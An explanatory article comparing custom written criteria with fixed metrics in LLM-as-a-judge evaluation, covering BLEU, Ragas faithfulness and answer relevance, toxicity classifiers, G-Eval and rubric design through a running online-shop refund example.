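# LLM-as-a-judge evaluation: custom written criteria compared with standard fixed metrics

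## What is a custom criterion, and what is a fixed metric?

In LLM-as-a-judge evaluation, a large language model (LLM) grades text produced by another system, usually another language model. Developers use it to test chatbots, summarisers and question-answering systems, and researchers use it to compare models. The grading standard can be a custom criterion, which whoever runs the evaluation writes in plain language for a particular application, or a fixed metric, which is ready-made. Examples of fixed metrics are faithfulness (how far the source text supports an answer's claims), answer relevance (how far the answer addresses the question, whether or not it is true) and toxicity (how rude, hateful or threatening the text is).

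Open-ended output is hard to grade. A program can mark a multiple-choice test by comparing letters with an answer key, but it cannot mark a paragraph of advice that way, because many different paragraphs would do equally well, and some that look almost the same as a good one would be wrong.

Suppose an online shop's support assistant answers customers from a written returns policy. It retrieves the relevant passage and a language model writes the reply, a setup called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Under the policy, customers have 30 days to return goods, and the shop exchanges opened headphones but does not refund them. The shop also requires the assistant to offer a human agent whenever it refuses a refund, but this rule is not in the policy. A customer asks for a refund on headphones opened last week. The assistant politely replies that the shop cannot refund opened headphones but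 will exchange them within 30 days. This reply is consistent with the policy and answers the question, but it is faulty because it doesn't offer a human agent.

### From word overlap to judge models

The first widely used automatic scores came from machine translation, where human evaluation could take weeks or months and developers wanted to check changes daily. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, proposed to measure how close a machine's translation comes to translations by people. The program counts how many of the machine's words and phrases, up to four words long, also occur in the human reference translations. It caps the credit for repetition: a candidate that consists of "the" seven times scores 2/7 on single words against "The cat is on the mat", not 7/7. It then combines the four proportions, p₁ for single words up to p₄ for four-word phrases, into one number:

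BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 when the machine's output is longer than the references and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the length of the output and r the length of the references. Without it, a two-word fragment whose words both occur in a reference would get a perfect score. Two years later, *ROUGE* (2004) applied the same idea to summaries by counting the words, word sequences and word pairs that a summary shares with human-written ones.

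When BLEU was introduced, its scores had a correlation of 0.99 with the ratings of English-speaking judges. That figure rests on only five data points, three machine systems and two human translators, and the humans scored far above the machines, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Papineni and colleagues also said that BLEU works only as an average over a whole test set. On a single sentence, a system that writes "East Asian economy" gets a much lower score if every reference says "economy of East Asia".

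Word-overlap scores work poorly for conversation. Two good translations of a sentence tend to share words because they share a meaning, but two good replies to a message may share neither. In *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) describe a speaker who suggests going to see a film. The recorded human reply turns the idea down and asks for something active. A chatbot's "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" is also reasonable but would get a BLEU score of 0. When they compared automatic scores with human ratings of individual replies, the best word-overlap score reached a rank correlation of 0.36 on Twitter conversations (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one). On technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, none of the scores had a correlation distinguishable from zero. Ratings from two randomly chosen halves of the human raters correlated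 at about 0.95, so disagreement among the raters does not explain the low correlations.

The shop would have the same problem. Suppose its reference answer is "We cannot refund opened headphones." The reply "We can refund opened headphones" shares four of the five words but would cost the shop money. The reply "Sorry, an exchange is the only option once the box is open" is correct but shares none of them.

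By 2023 language models had become good enough to do the grading themselves. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called this approach "LLM-as-a-judge" and made the first systematic study of it. Users strongly preferred chat models trained on human feedback to the raw models underneath, but the two scored about the same on standard benchmarks of short, checkable answers. It was too hard to write grading rules for open-ended questions, which also had no reference answers for BLEU or ROUGE to compare against. So the researchers showed GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, a question with two answers and asked which was better. GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched each other.

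In the same year, *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 written criteria for scoring news summaries that people had already rated. GPT-4's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.514 with the human ratings, against 0.165 for a common version of ROUGE. These correlations are over individual summaries, so they can't be compared directly with BLEU's 0.99, which is over whole systems. UniEval, a smaller model trained for evaluation, had already beaten word-overlap metrics by a wide margin, with a correlation of 0.474 on the same summaries.

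Judge models are easier to adapt to new tasks than earlier methods. BLEU and ROUGE require new reference texts for a new task, and a trained evaluator may need new labelled examples, while a judge model needs only a new prompt. The survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2025) lists this adaptability first among the method's merits, but also notes that small changes to the prompt can alter the scores.

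Improvements in machine writing have made word overlap less useful, even for summaries. *References Matter* (2025) found that reference-based scores generally correlated better with human ratings on a collection of pre-LLM summaries than on one that included LLM output. Adding more human references improved the correlation on the older collection but left it unchanged or slightly lower on the newer one. The collections also differ in other ways, but the result fits earlier findings that such correlations fall as the texts improve.

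Older fixed metrics are still widely used. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 95% of papers used automatic metrics throughout that period, and BLEU and ROUGE remained among the most common. In machine translation, 87% of papers still report BLEU. Researchers mostly add newer measures alongside the old ones, which Yang and colleagues call "metric inertia". The share of papers using a judge model rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Judge models have replaced word-overlap metrics mainly for grading open-ended text, which those metrics did badly.

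### Three things called a fixed metric

A judge model is a language model used to grade another system's output. It may choose the better of two answers or score a single answer, with or without a reference answer.

A custom criterion is a standard written in plain language for one application, or even one prompt, and applied by a judge model. For the shop it might read: "Fail the reply if it refuses a refund without offering to connect the customer with a human agent. Otherwise pass it." Several criteria together make a rubric, which can use pass/fail items or describe each score level.

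A fixed metric is a ready-made measure with one definition for every application. The name covers three quite different pieces of machinery:

- A formula over a reference answer. BLEU and ROUGE belong here, and so does exact match, the share of answers identical to the reference. The same texts always give the same score.
- A trained classifier. Its developers show a model many labelled examples, and the model learns to sort new text into the same classes. FactCC, for instance, predicts whether a summary is consistent with its source document. The definition of a fault lies in the training examples.
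- A judge model with a preset prompt. The authors of an evaluation library write the grading instructions once, and every user runs them unchanged. Many current faithfulness scores, including the one in the open-source library Ragas, rely on a judge model in this way.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. When Yang and colleagues had people sort the methods in published papers, they did not always agree on whether a learned metric was an automatic metric or a judge.

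The preset prompt is the fixed metric that matters most for the comparison with custom criteria, because both use a judge model. Google Cloud's *Define your evaluation metrics* shows how similar the two can be. The service offers preset metrics for grounding (also called faithfulness) and safety, each of which has a judge model apply a single set of scoring guidelines to every example. Users can also build their own metric. The sample grades how simple a story is for a five-year-old, using an instruction, two criteria (simple words and short sentences) and a description of each score from 1 to 5. Ragas' *Rubric-Based Evaluation* describes a similar option in that library, where a user can supply one rubric for a whole dataset or a separate one for each sample.

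Much of the argument about custom criteria and fixed metrics is therefore about two judge prompts, one written by a library's developers and the other by the user. Evidence that a judge model beats ROUGE supports both prompts, so it can't be used to choose between them. That choice depends on whether the prompt describes the faults that matter in the application and whether anyone has tested it there.

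*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) borrows from measurement theory, the branch of social science concerned with how to put numbers on abstract ideas such as democracy. An evaluator first defines a concept, then chooses criteria that stand in for it, and only then collects scores. A score is valid if it gives information about the concept as defined. On this view, a ready-made definition needs checking in a new setting because it was written for a different one. The paper also advises evaluators to draw on expert definitions where these exist, and to explain how they validated any new one. The shop's managers know their human-agent rule better than any library author could, but they have probably thought less than the library author about what "supported by the source" should mean.

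Google Cloud recommends a recent method that falls between the two, called adaptive rubrics, in which a model writes a new list of pass/fail tests for each prompt before another step grades the response. For a prompt requesting an optimistic four-sentence summary of an article on renewable energy, the tests might check whether the response summarizes the article, has four sentences and has an optimistic tone. A response that ends on problems with the electricity grid fails only the tone test and scores two out of three, or 66.7%. These tests count as custom criteria because they apply to one prompt, even though no person wrote them. But a generator that works only from the customer's question could not include the shop's human-agent rule, so the developer would have to supply it as a guideline, which the service allows.

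### Four outcomes and three measures of agreement

To find out whether a check works, people judge a sample of the same outputs themselves. Their verdicts are called human labels. For a pass/fail check, each output in the sample then falls into one of four groups, based on the check's verdict and the human label.

| | People find the reply acceptable | People find the reply faulty |
|---|---|---|
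| **The check passes it** | Correct pass | Miss |
| **The check flags it** | False positive | Correct flag |

If the shop runs only a faithfulness metric, the headphones reply is a miss, because the policy supports every claim in it and the reply still breaks the shop's rule. Suppose the assistant now adds the offer of a human agent. A faithfulness metric might flag the new sentence on the ground that the returns policy nowhere mentions agents, and that would be a false positive. (Some papers count a good output as the "positive" result, which reverses the names. Here a false positive is always an acceptable output that the check flags.)

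Studies often summarize these boxes, or a set of numerical scores, as a single figure. Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The Spearman and Kendall versions use only the order of the scores. Mean error is the average distance between the judge's score and the human score, usually ignoring which is higher. Two sets of scores can correlate perfectly and still differ. If people give three replies 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 and the mean error is one point.

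Chance-corrected agreement is the agreement between raters beyond what guessing would produce. Cohen's kappa measures it for two raters who sort items into categories:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose people label 100 of the shop's replies and find 10 faulty. The judge also flags 10, but only 5 of those are replies that people found faulty. The judge and the people agree on 5 faulty replies and 85 acceptable ones, which is 90% agreement. Two raters who each flagged a tenth of the replies at random would agree on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. A judge that passed every reply would also reach 90% agreement, but its kappa would be 0.

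In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*, Yan treats kappas from 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate agreement. Yan is sceptical of correlation figures, partly because most of them ignore chance and partly because it is hard to tell from them how many bad outputs the judge catches and how many good ones it flags, which is what a developer needs to know. Kappa also leaves out those numbers. You can't tell from the kappa of 0.44 in the shop's sample that the judge misses half of the faulty replies and wrongly flags about 6% of the good ones (5 of 90).

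Krippendorff's alpha extends the same correction to any number of raters, to incomplete ratings and to numerical scales where small disagreements should count less than large ones. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level. Researchers also use it to measure how much people agree with each other, which can be very little. Liu, Iter and colleagues cite a study in which people compared summaries by freelance writers with summaries by GPT-3.5, and alpha among the human raters was 0.07. When human labels are this inconsistent, a judge model's low score may reflect disagreement among the people as much as errors by the judge.

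## How do standard metrics score faithfulness, relevance and toxicity?

The Ragas library scores faithfulness and answer relevance with preset judge prompts followed by simple arithmetic. Es, James and colleagues (2023) published both the prompts and the formulas in *Ragas*. They designed the metrics for developers of RAG systems, who usually have no reference answers, so the calculations need only the question, the retrieved text and the reply. Toxicity metrics come from online comment moderation, and the best known are trained classifiers.

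### Faithfulness

Ragas calculates faithfulness in three steps:

1. A judge model receives the question and the reply, and turns each sentence of the reply into one or more short claims.
2. The judge model receives the retrieved text and the list of claims. For each claim it writes a brief explanation and then a verdict, yes or no, on whether the text supports it.
3. The program divides the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

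faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

Suppose the shop's returns policy also requires a receipt but does not mention postage. The assistant replies: "We can't refund opened headphones, but we can exchange them. You have 30 days to send them back, with your receipt. Return postage is free." The judge model might find five claims here: opened headphones can't be refunded, they can be exchanged, the customer has 30 days to return them, a receipt is required, and return postage is free. The policy supports all of them except the one about postage, so the score is 4/5, or 0.8. The score would be the same even if the shop does pay for postage, because the metric measures whether the retrieved text supports each claim, not whether the claim is true.

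Small changes to the example show how the formula behaves.

| Change to the example | Supported / all claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| The last sentence promises a 500-dollar voucher instead of free postage | 4/5 | 0.80 |
| The judge model treats "no refund" and "exchange" as one claim | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| The assistant adds five more facts from the policy | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| The assistant leaves out the sentence on postage | 4/4 | 1.00 |

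Every claim has the same weight, so an expensive false promise lowers the score no more than a cheap one. Adding correct facts to a reply raises its score even if the false promise remains. The score also depends on how finely the judge model splits sentences into claims, which has nothing to do with the quality of the reply. A reply with no claims, such as "Happy to help!", gives 0/0, which is undefined.

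In an example from Ragas' *Faithfulness* documentation, the source gives Einstein's date of birth as 14 March 1879, and the answer is "Einstein was born in Germany on 20th March 1879." The answer scores 0.5 because the source supports one of its two claims, the country but not the date. The correct half would not help someone who wanted to know the date. A shop that cannot tolerate any invented promise would have to fail every reply that scores below 1.0 and ignore the average.

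A faithfulness score of 1.0 doesn't show that the retrieved text was correct or complete. Suppose a shop has shortened its return period from 60 days to 30, but the search step still finds the old page. The reply "You have 60 days to return them" is wrong but scores 1.0 because it matches that page. The search step can also miss a relevant page. *AI Assurance* (2026), a paper on testing business AI systems, describes answers that are incomplete for this reason, although the model faithfully used everything it received. Es and colleagues also proposed a metric called context relevance, which measures the share of retrieved sentences that help to answer the question. The outdated page could score well on that too, since its sentences are about the right subject.

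The formula also doesn't measure whether a reply leaves out something it should have included, so the headphones reply without the offer of a human agent scores 1.0.

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) shows how omission can improve a score of this kind. The experiment used 916 answers that a detector had flagged, and a language model checked each claim in them against the source. In one version, every claim that failed the check was deleted. In another, a model tried to rewrite the claim, with source text or deletion as the fallback. Judge models then checked the answers for remaining unsupported content. According to the main judge, deletion lowered the share of faulty answers by 39 percentage points and kept 64% of the text, while rewriting lowered it by 28 points and kept 80%. Deletion also ranked first with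 two other judges, though they measured smaller reductions of 26 and 4 points.

The program deleted some correct information. In one answer, it deleted the whole claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison," although only the arrest date lacked support. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure whether the shorter answers were still useful, but they warn that developers can make such a system score as well as they like on a hallucination metric by deleting more of each answer.

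Replacing an unsupported claim with text from the source can be just as bad. In the same experiment, the program replaced a claim about a restaurant's classy ambiance with the source's remark that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming", which is faithful to the source but has nothing to do with ambiance.

Faithfulness is a kind of precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported. Detecting omissions requires recall, which measures how much of the expected content the answer includes. *Seeing Through the MIRAGE* (Martin, Walden and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring both for RAG systems. Its precision measure is close to Ragas faithfulness, and its recall measure counts how many claims from a reference list appear in the answer. *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025) describes a competition for RAG systems that also used a version of Ragas faithfulness, alongside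 a separate score that included coverage of the vital information in a reference answer.

For the headphones question, the shop's list might have four items: no refund, an exchange, 30 days and the offer of a human agent. The faulty reply contains three of them, so its recall is 0.75. The score is below 1 only because the shop put the offer on the list, which more or less amounts to writing a custom criterion.

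Martin and colleagues also had people do the checking, which removes errors by the judge model from the comparison. They checked articles that a system had written from videos. Their verdicts on whether the videos supported each claim had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with human ratings of the articles' overall quality. The correlation was 0.66 for a combined score for precision and recall against a reference article, also checked by people. The sample was small, with three versions of one system on ten topics, but the result suggests that even a perfect faithfulness check would be a poor measure of whether an answer is good.

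### Entailment checkers

The checking step can be done by an entailment checker, a small model, instead of a large language model. It takes a source text and a sentence, and outputs a number for how likely it is that the text supports the sentence. Ragas lets users run this step with one such model, Vectara's HHEM-2.1-Open, while a judge model still splits the reply into claims.

*MiniCheck* (2024) describes another checker, which counts a sentence as supported if its score is above 0.5. When there are several documents, it compares the sentence with each one separately and accepts it if any single document supports it. It treats a sentence as unsupported whether the source contradicts it or doesn't address it, so "You have 90 days" and "Return postage is free" would get the same verdict when checked against the shop's policy.

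Sentences that contain several facts are hard to check. In one example, a guest on a news programme accepts that airlines can't control the weather but rejects the same excuse for labour problems. One sentence in a summary of the programme has experts disagreeing with the airlines about both. It contains four facts, and three of them are right. To find the wrong one, a checker has to test each fact and combine remarks from different parts of the transcript, which earlier small checkers did poorly.

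Labelled examples of such errors are scarce, so the MiniCheck researchers had GPT-4 make them. For a given claim, GPT-4 wrote a document in which each fact follows only from two sentences taken together. It then rewrote the document without one of those sentences, which most likely left the claim unsupported. In the shop's case, the claim that opened headphones get no refund is supported only if the document contains both "Headphones count as audio goods" and "We do not refund opened audio goods". A second procedure removed one sentence at a time from human-written documents and checked which claims were still supported. The two procedures produced 14,000 training examples, and the researchers added 21,000 from an existing entailment dataset. Because GPT-4 did much of the writing and checking, the finished model's standard for what counts as support comes partly from GPT-4.

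*MiniCheck* assumes that each sentence can be understood on its own and that one document is enough to support it. Both assumptions can fail in practice. "They can be exchanged" is unclear unless another step first replaces "they" with "opened headphones". If a sentence combines a fact from the returns policy with one from the warranty page, the checker will reject it unless the developer joins the two pages.

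The 0.5 cut-off also needs care because the share of claims it rejects can vary by task. Mulakkayala and colleagues used it with a prompted language model as the checker. The median support score was 0.97 for claims in summaries and 0.56 for claims in answers to questions, so the cut-off rejected 34% of the claims in summaries and 50% of those in answers.

Small checkers were once close to the best large models. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) measured an accuracy of 83.1% for MiniCheck and 84.3% for GPT-4o on about 3,000 human-labelled claims from biographies. In *SIRIN* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini, without special training, did better than two small trained checkers on all three kinds of task, though a four-billion-parameter model trained for the job did better still.

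A better checker doesn't solve the problem of outdated sources or omissions, because it performs the same check as the judge model it replaces. Statements about what a source lacks are also hard to verify. "Our policy doesn't cover gift cards" may be a good reply, but confirming it requires establishing that no page covers gift cards. Martin and colleagues list such refusals as a limitation of their method, partly because the entailment models had not been trained on claims like these.

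### Answer relevance

To measure answer relevance, Ragas has a judge model read the reply and write questions that the reply would answer, three by default. If the reply is relevant, these should be close in meaning to the customer's question.

To measure closeness, an embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is

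sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |a| is the length of a. It equals 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. With q for the embedding of the real question and q₁ to qₙ for those of the generated ones, the score is the mean:

answer relevance = (1/n) × [sim(q, q₁) + … + sim(q, qₙ)]

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the customer's question, "Can I get a refund on the headphones I opened last week?", has the embedding (3, 4).

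| Question generated from the reply | Embedding | Similarity to the real question |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I get a refund on opened headphones?" | (3, 4) | 25/25 = 1.00 |
| "What can I do with headphones I have opened?" | (4, 3) | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| "How long do I have to exchange an item?" | (5, 0) | 15/25 = 0.60 |

The mean is 2.56/3, or about 0.85.

The method is meant to penalise incomplete answers and unnecessary detail. In an example from Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, the question is where France is and what its capital is. From the answer "France is in western Europe", a judge model can generate only questions about location, which are not very similar to the real question. But the scale has no natural pass mark. In another example, the question is when the first Super Bowl took place, and the answer gives only the date. That answer seems as relevant as it could be, but it scores 0.917.

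Es and colleagues deliberately left truth out of this metric, so contradictory answers can get the same score. "Yes, we refund opened headphones" and "No, we don't refund opened headphones" both answer "Do you refund opened headphones?", and the judge model could generate identical questions from them. The metric doesn't penalize the outdated reply about 60 days either.

Following the shop's human-agent rule may lower a reply's score here. If the assistant adds "Would you like me to connect you with a colleague?", one of the generated questions might be "Can I talk to a person?". That is further from the customer's question, so it would lower the mean and leave the correct reply scoring below the faulty one.

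Later versions of the method penalize evasive replies. AutoRAG-Research's *Response Relevancy*, which reproduces the Ragas calculation, sets the score to 0 if the judge model marks the reply as noncommittal every time it generates a question. This penalty makes sense when an assistant dodges a question it could answer, but it could also give a 0 to "I'm not sure, so let me find a colleague who knows", which is the reply the shop wants when its policy does not cover a case. Other libraries use the name "answer relevance" for a different calculation, in which a judge model rates each statement in the reply as relevant or not.

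### Toxicity

Perspective API became the standard tool for measuring toxicity. Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run the free service since 2017 and will close it at the end of 2026. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make someone leave the conversation. The service returns a score from 0 to 1 for toxicity and, on request, for narrower attributes such as insults, threats and profanity.

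*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Jigsaw and Google built the model. It processes text as individual bytes, not whole words, which makes it harder to evade with misspellings and emoji. The developers first trained it to fill in missing stretches of text, using web pages and about 4.6 billion comments and messages. They then trained it to predict toxicity, using 38 million mostly English records that were derived from comments sent to the service and labelled by human annotators. Its scores therefore depend on what those annotators considered toxic.

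Hanu's *Detoxify*, the most used open alternative, has three models trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions. The comments came from Wikipedia and from Civil Comments, a commenting tool used on about 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, according to TensorFlow's description of the data. Up to ten annotators rated each comment as very toxic, toxic, hard to say or not toxic, and the training labels combine their ratings.

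Perspective and Detoxify are both meant to output a probability. In Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion of Detoxify, the example comment "You are an idiot" scores 0.8, meaning that 8 out of 10 people would find it toxic. A reply in the discussion confirms that Detoxify's scores have the same meaning and suggests starting with a cut-off of 0.7.

Perspective's toxicity score is the probability that a reader would see a text as toxic, not a measure of how severe the toxicity is. A mild insult that everybody recognises should therefore score close to 1, while a vicious coded remark that few readers understand should score low. In 2017 MIT Technology Review reported that an early version of Perspective gave "Trump sucks" 96% and "The Holocaust never happened" 21%. The separate "severe toxicity" score is also a probability, in this case that a reader would see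 the text as severely toxic.

It is also doubtful that the scores are good probabilities. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, argue that they correspond neither to severity nor to agreement among annotators, and that Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset that was half toxic and half not. Scores normalised this way would overstate the probability of toxicity where toxic text is rare. Suppose 0.8 is the correct probability for a half-toxic dataset. Toxic texts are then four times as likely as other texts to get that score. If only 1 in 100 of the shop's replies is toxic, the odds that a reply with this score is toxic are 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%.

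Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective's published definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, whereas the instructions to annotators accepted either. People also differ in what they consider toxic. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, a survey of 17,280 people, found that those who had been harassed were more likely to call a comment toxic. Scores also vary with language. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Bias*, found that a platform relying on Perspective would on average moderate four times as many tweets in German as it would if the same tweets were translated into English.

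These scores don't reflect context, because the classifier receives only the text. If a customer writes that the headphones were a present for someone who has just died, "Great, enjoy your exchange!" is a dreadful reply, but none of its words are toxic. Harmless text can also be scored as toxic. Hanu warns that Detoxify is likely to classify a comment with swearing as toxic even if the author is joking or self-deprecating. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scores only the first 501 characters, so an insult at the end of a long reply has no effect. Its published documentation doesn't mention this limit. Both tools measure only how text comes across to readers, so a polite reply that cheats a customer out of a refund would get a low toxicity score.

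Some evaluation libraries measure toxicity by having a judge model count toxic statements. In the open-source library DeepEval, the judge lists the opinions in a reply and marks each one as toxic or not, and the score is the fraction marked toxic. This fraction is not a probability, and it does not measure severity. A death threat among nine harmless opinions scores 0.1, while a mild insult on its own scores 1.0.

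Weights & Biases' *Toxicity Scorer* grades text for severity from 0 to 3 in each of five categories, such as religious bias or violence and abuse. It flags the text if any category reaches 2 or if the total reaches 5. A text that scores 1 in every category is therefore flagged, even though no single category reaches 2.

So a toxicity score of 0.25 from Perspective means something different from a 0.25 from DeepEval. Newer "guard models" such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let the user supply the definition in a written policy, then classify text according to it. Hartmann and colleagues consider this an improvement in handling context, but note that whoever writes the prompt then chooses the definition.

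## How does a judge model turn a written criterion into a score?

A judge model receives the criterion in a prompt, together with the text to grade, and writes an answer. A program then reads a verdict or a number from that answer. A complete prompt for the shop's human-agent rule could look like this:

> Task: Check whether a reply from an online shop's support assistant meets the criterion below. Ignore everything else about it.
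>
> Criterion: Fail the reply if it refuses a refund without offering to connect the customer with a human agent. Otherwise pass it. Offering an exchange instead of a refund counts as refusing a refund. Pointing the customer to the help page does not count as offering an agent.
>
> Material: The customer wrote, "Can I get a refund on the headphones I opened last week?" The assistant replied, "We can't refund opened headphones, but you can exchange them within 30 days."
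>
> Answer format: Quote the words that decide your verdict and explain it in one sentence. Then write PASS or FAIL on a separate line.

The judge model should quote the refusal, note that the reply offers no agent, and write FAIL on the last line. The program reads only that line and records 0 for FAIL or 1 for PASS. The average of these scores over many replies is the pass rate.

The last two sentences of the criterion settle borderline cases that a shorter version would leave to the judge model. A judge model may also ignore a fault if the prompt doesn't mention it. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had three Claude models grade reports on the security weaknesses of made-up cloud systems. The researchers had planted the weaknesses, so they knew which reports were complete. When the prompt asked only for an overall verdict, the models passed every correct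 report but also passed 75%, 83% and 100% of the reports that missed a planted weakness.

The material here omits the returns policy because the judge model can check this rule without it. DeepEval's guide to its G-Eval metric warns that irrelevant material makes scores worse. A prompt can also include graded examples. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for grading with rubrics, balances passes and fails among these examples so that the judge model doesn't infer from them how common failure is.

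The answer format puts an explanation before the verdict. *A Closer Look into Using Large Language Models for Automatic Evaluation* (2023) found that ChatGPT's ratings were closer to human ratings when it had to explain them. Rao and Callison-Burch also require a reason for every verdict, but they warn that these reasons are rationalizations and don't replace human review.

Some criteria need a third verdict, "not applicable", in addition to pass and fail. Suppose 10 of the shop's 100 replies refuse a refund, and 5 of those 10 don't offer an agent. With only two verdicts, the pass rate is 95%, although the assistant broke the rule half of the times it applied. Marking the other 90 replies "not applicable" would let the program leave them out and report 50%. Autorubric has a similar verdict for cases where the judge model lacks the information to decide. The user chooses whether to skip these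 cases or count them as zero, partial credit or a fail.

### G-Eval

The prompt above leaves the judge model to work out how to apply the rule. In G-Eval, the method that Liu and colleagues tested on news summaries, the model first writes its own instructions:

1. The evaluator writes a short introduction to the task and a criterion with a scale, such as coherence from 1 to 5.
2. The model expands the criterion into evaluation steps. For coherence, the steps were to find the article's main topic and key points, check whether the summary presents them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score.
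3. The model receives all of this with the article and the summary, and fills in a form that has room only for the score.
4. A program weights each possible score by the probability that the model gave it, and adds up the results.

The last step uses the way language models produce text. Before a model writes a token (a word, part of a word or a number), it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. With p(s) for the probability of score s, the formula is

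score = the sum of p(s) × s over all possible scores

Suppose the model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the scores 3, 4 and 5. Its most likely answer is 4, but the weighted score is 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1. If the probabilities for another summary are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the most likely answer is still 4, but the weighted score is 3.7.

Liu and colleagues added the weighting because the models usually gave whole numbers, even when prompted for decimals, and on some tasks gave nearly everything the same number. The resulting ties hid small differences in quality. But the weighted score doesn't show how certain the model is, since a model split evenly between 3 and 5 produces the same 4.0 as one completely certain of 4.

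GPT-4's token probabilities were not available at the time, so the researchers ran each prompt 20 times and used how often each score appeared as its probability. Four 3s, ten 4s and six 5s would again give a score of 4.1.

The written steps and the weighting each made only a small difference. The correlation with human ratings fell from 0.514 to 0.502 without the weighting and to 0.500 without the steps. Simply asking GPT-4 to score each quality from 1 to 5 gave a correlation of 0.479, so most of the result came from the model.

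Current libraries use the name G-Eval for somewhat different calculations. In DeepEval, the user supplies either a criterion or the evaluation steps. Given only a criterion, the model writes new steps on every run, which makes the scores less consistent. DeepEval's developers therefore advise users to keep the same steps once they are happy with them. For the shop, these could be "Check whether the reply refuses a refund" and "If it does, check whether it offers to connect the customer with a human agent". DeepEval returns a score from 0 to 1 with a reason, and by default a reply needs at least 0.5 to pass. A strict mode allows only 0 or 1, which suits the shop's rule better.

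In Opik, another evaluation library, the *G-Eval* judge gives a whole number from 0 to 10, which Opik divides by 10. Opik also weights the score by probability, using the 20 most likely tokens. Some newer models, including some in the GPT-5 family, may not provide these probabilities, so scores can change when the user switches judge models. Opik also offers ready-made G-Eval prompts for criteria such as compliance risk and answer relevance. These are fixed metrics, although they use a method designed for user-written criteria.

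### Scales and pass/fail items

A written criterion can take several forms. The table shows what each might produce for the faulty headphones reply.

| Form | What the shop might write | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| One overall scale | "Rate the reply's quality from 1 to 5." | 4 |
| Scale with described levels | "5: offers to connect the customer with an agent. 3: mentions agents but makes no offer. 1: refuses a refund and mentions no agent." | 1 |
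| Separate pass/fail items | "Answers the question." "Mentions the exchange." "Gives the 30-day limit." "Offers an agent if it refuses a refund." | Three passes, one fail |
| Weighted items for one prompt | "Says that opened headphones get no refund" (+5). "Offers an agent" (+8). "Promises a refund" (−10). | 5 of 13 points, or 0.38 |

An overall scale takes the least writing, but the judge model has to combine accuracy, tone, completeness and everything else into one number. A shop that sees a 4, for example, can't tell from the score that the reply broke a rule. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of chats in Brazilian Portuguese, avoids such scores because they are hard to reproduce, hide the reasons for the result and need a strong judge model. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, makes a similar criticism of G-Eval's single number.

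Describing each level of a scale makes the meaning of the scores more definite. Liu and colleagues did this for chatbot replies, defining 1 as generic and dull, 2 as somewhat interesting and 3 as interesting. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests health assistants that talk to patients, uses five levels and counts 3 or more as a pass. It uses a scale because a scale can separate two models that would both pass. Certain failures force a score of 1, so good work elsewhere can't hide a critical error. The score defaults to 4 if a routine conversation gives the assistant little chance to show a skill.

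A scale still needs a pass mark, and the right one can depend on the judge model. Asgari and colleagues used a general 1-to-5 scale on the security reports and passed only those that scored 5. With the smallest Claude model as judge, 12.5% of the correct reports passed, compared with 56.2% for the middle model and 79.2% for the largest. Lowering the pass mark to 3 with the middle model let through 95.8% of the reports that missed a weakness, whereas none had passed at 5.

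DeepEval lets users describe bands of scores from 0 to 10, and one of its examples labels 3 to 6 as "Mostly correct". The default pass mark of 0.5, equivalent to 5 on this scale, falls within that band, so a mostly correct answer fails with a 4 and passes with a 5.

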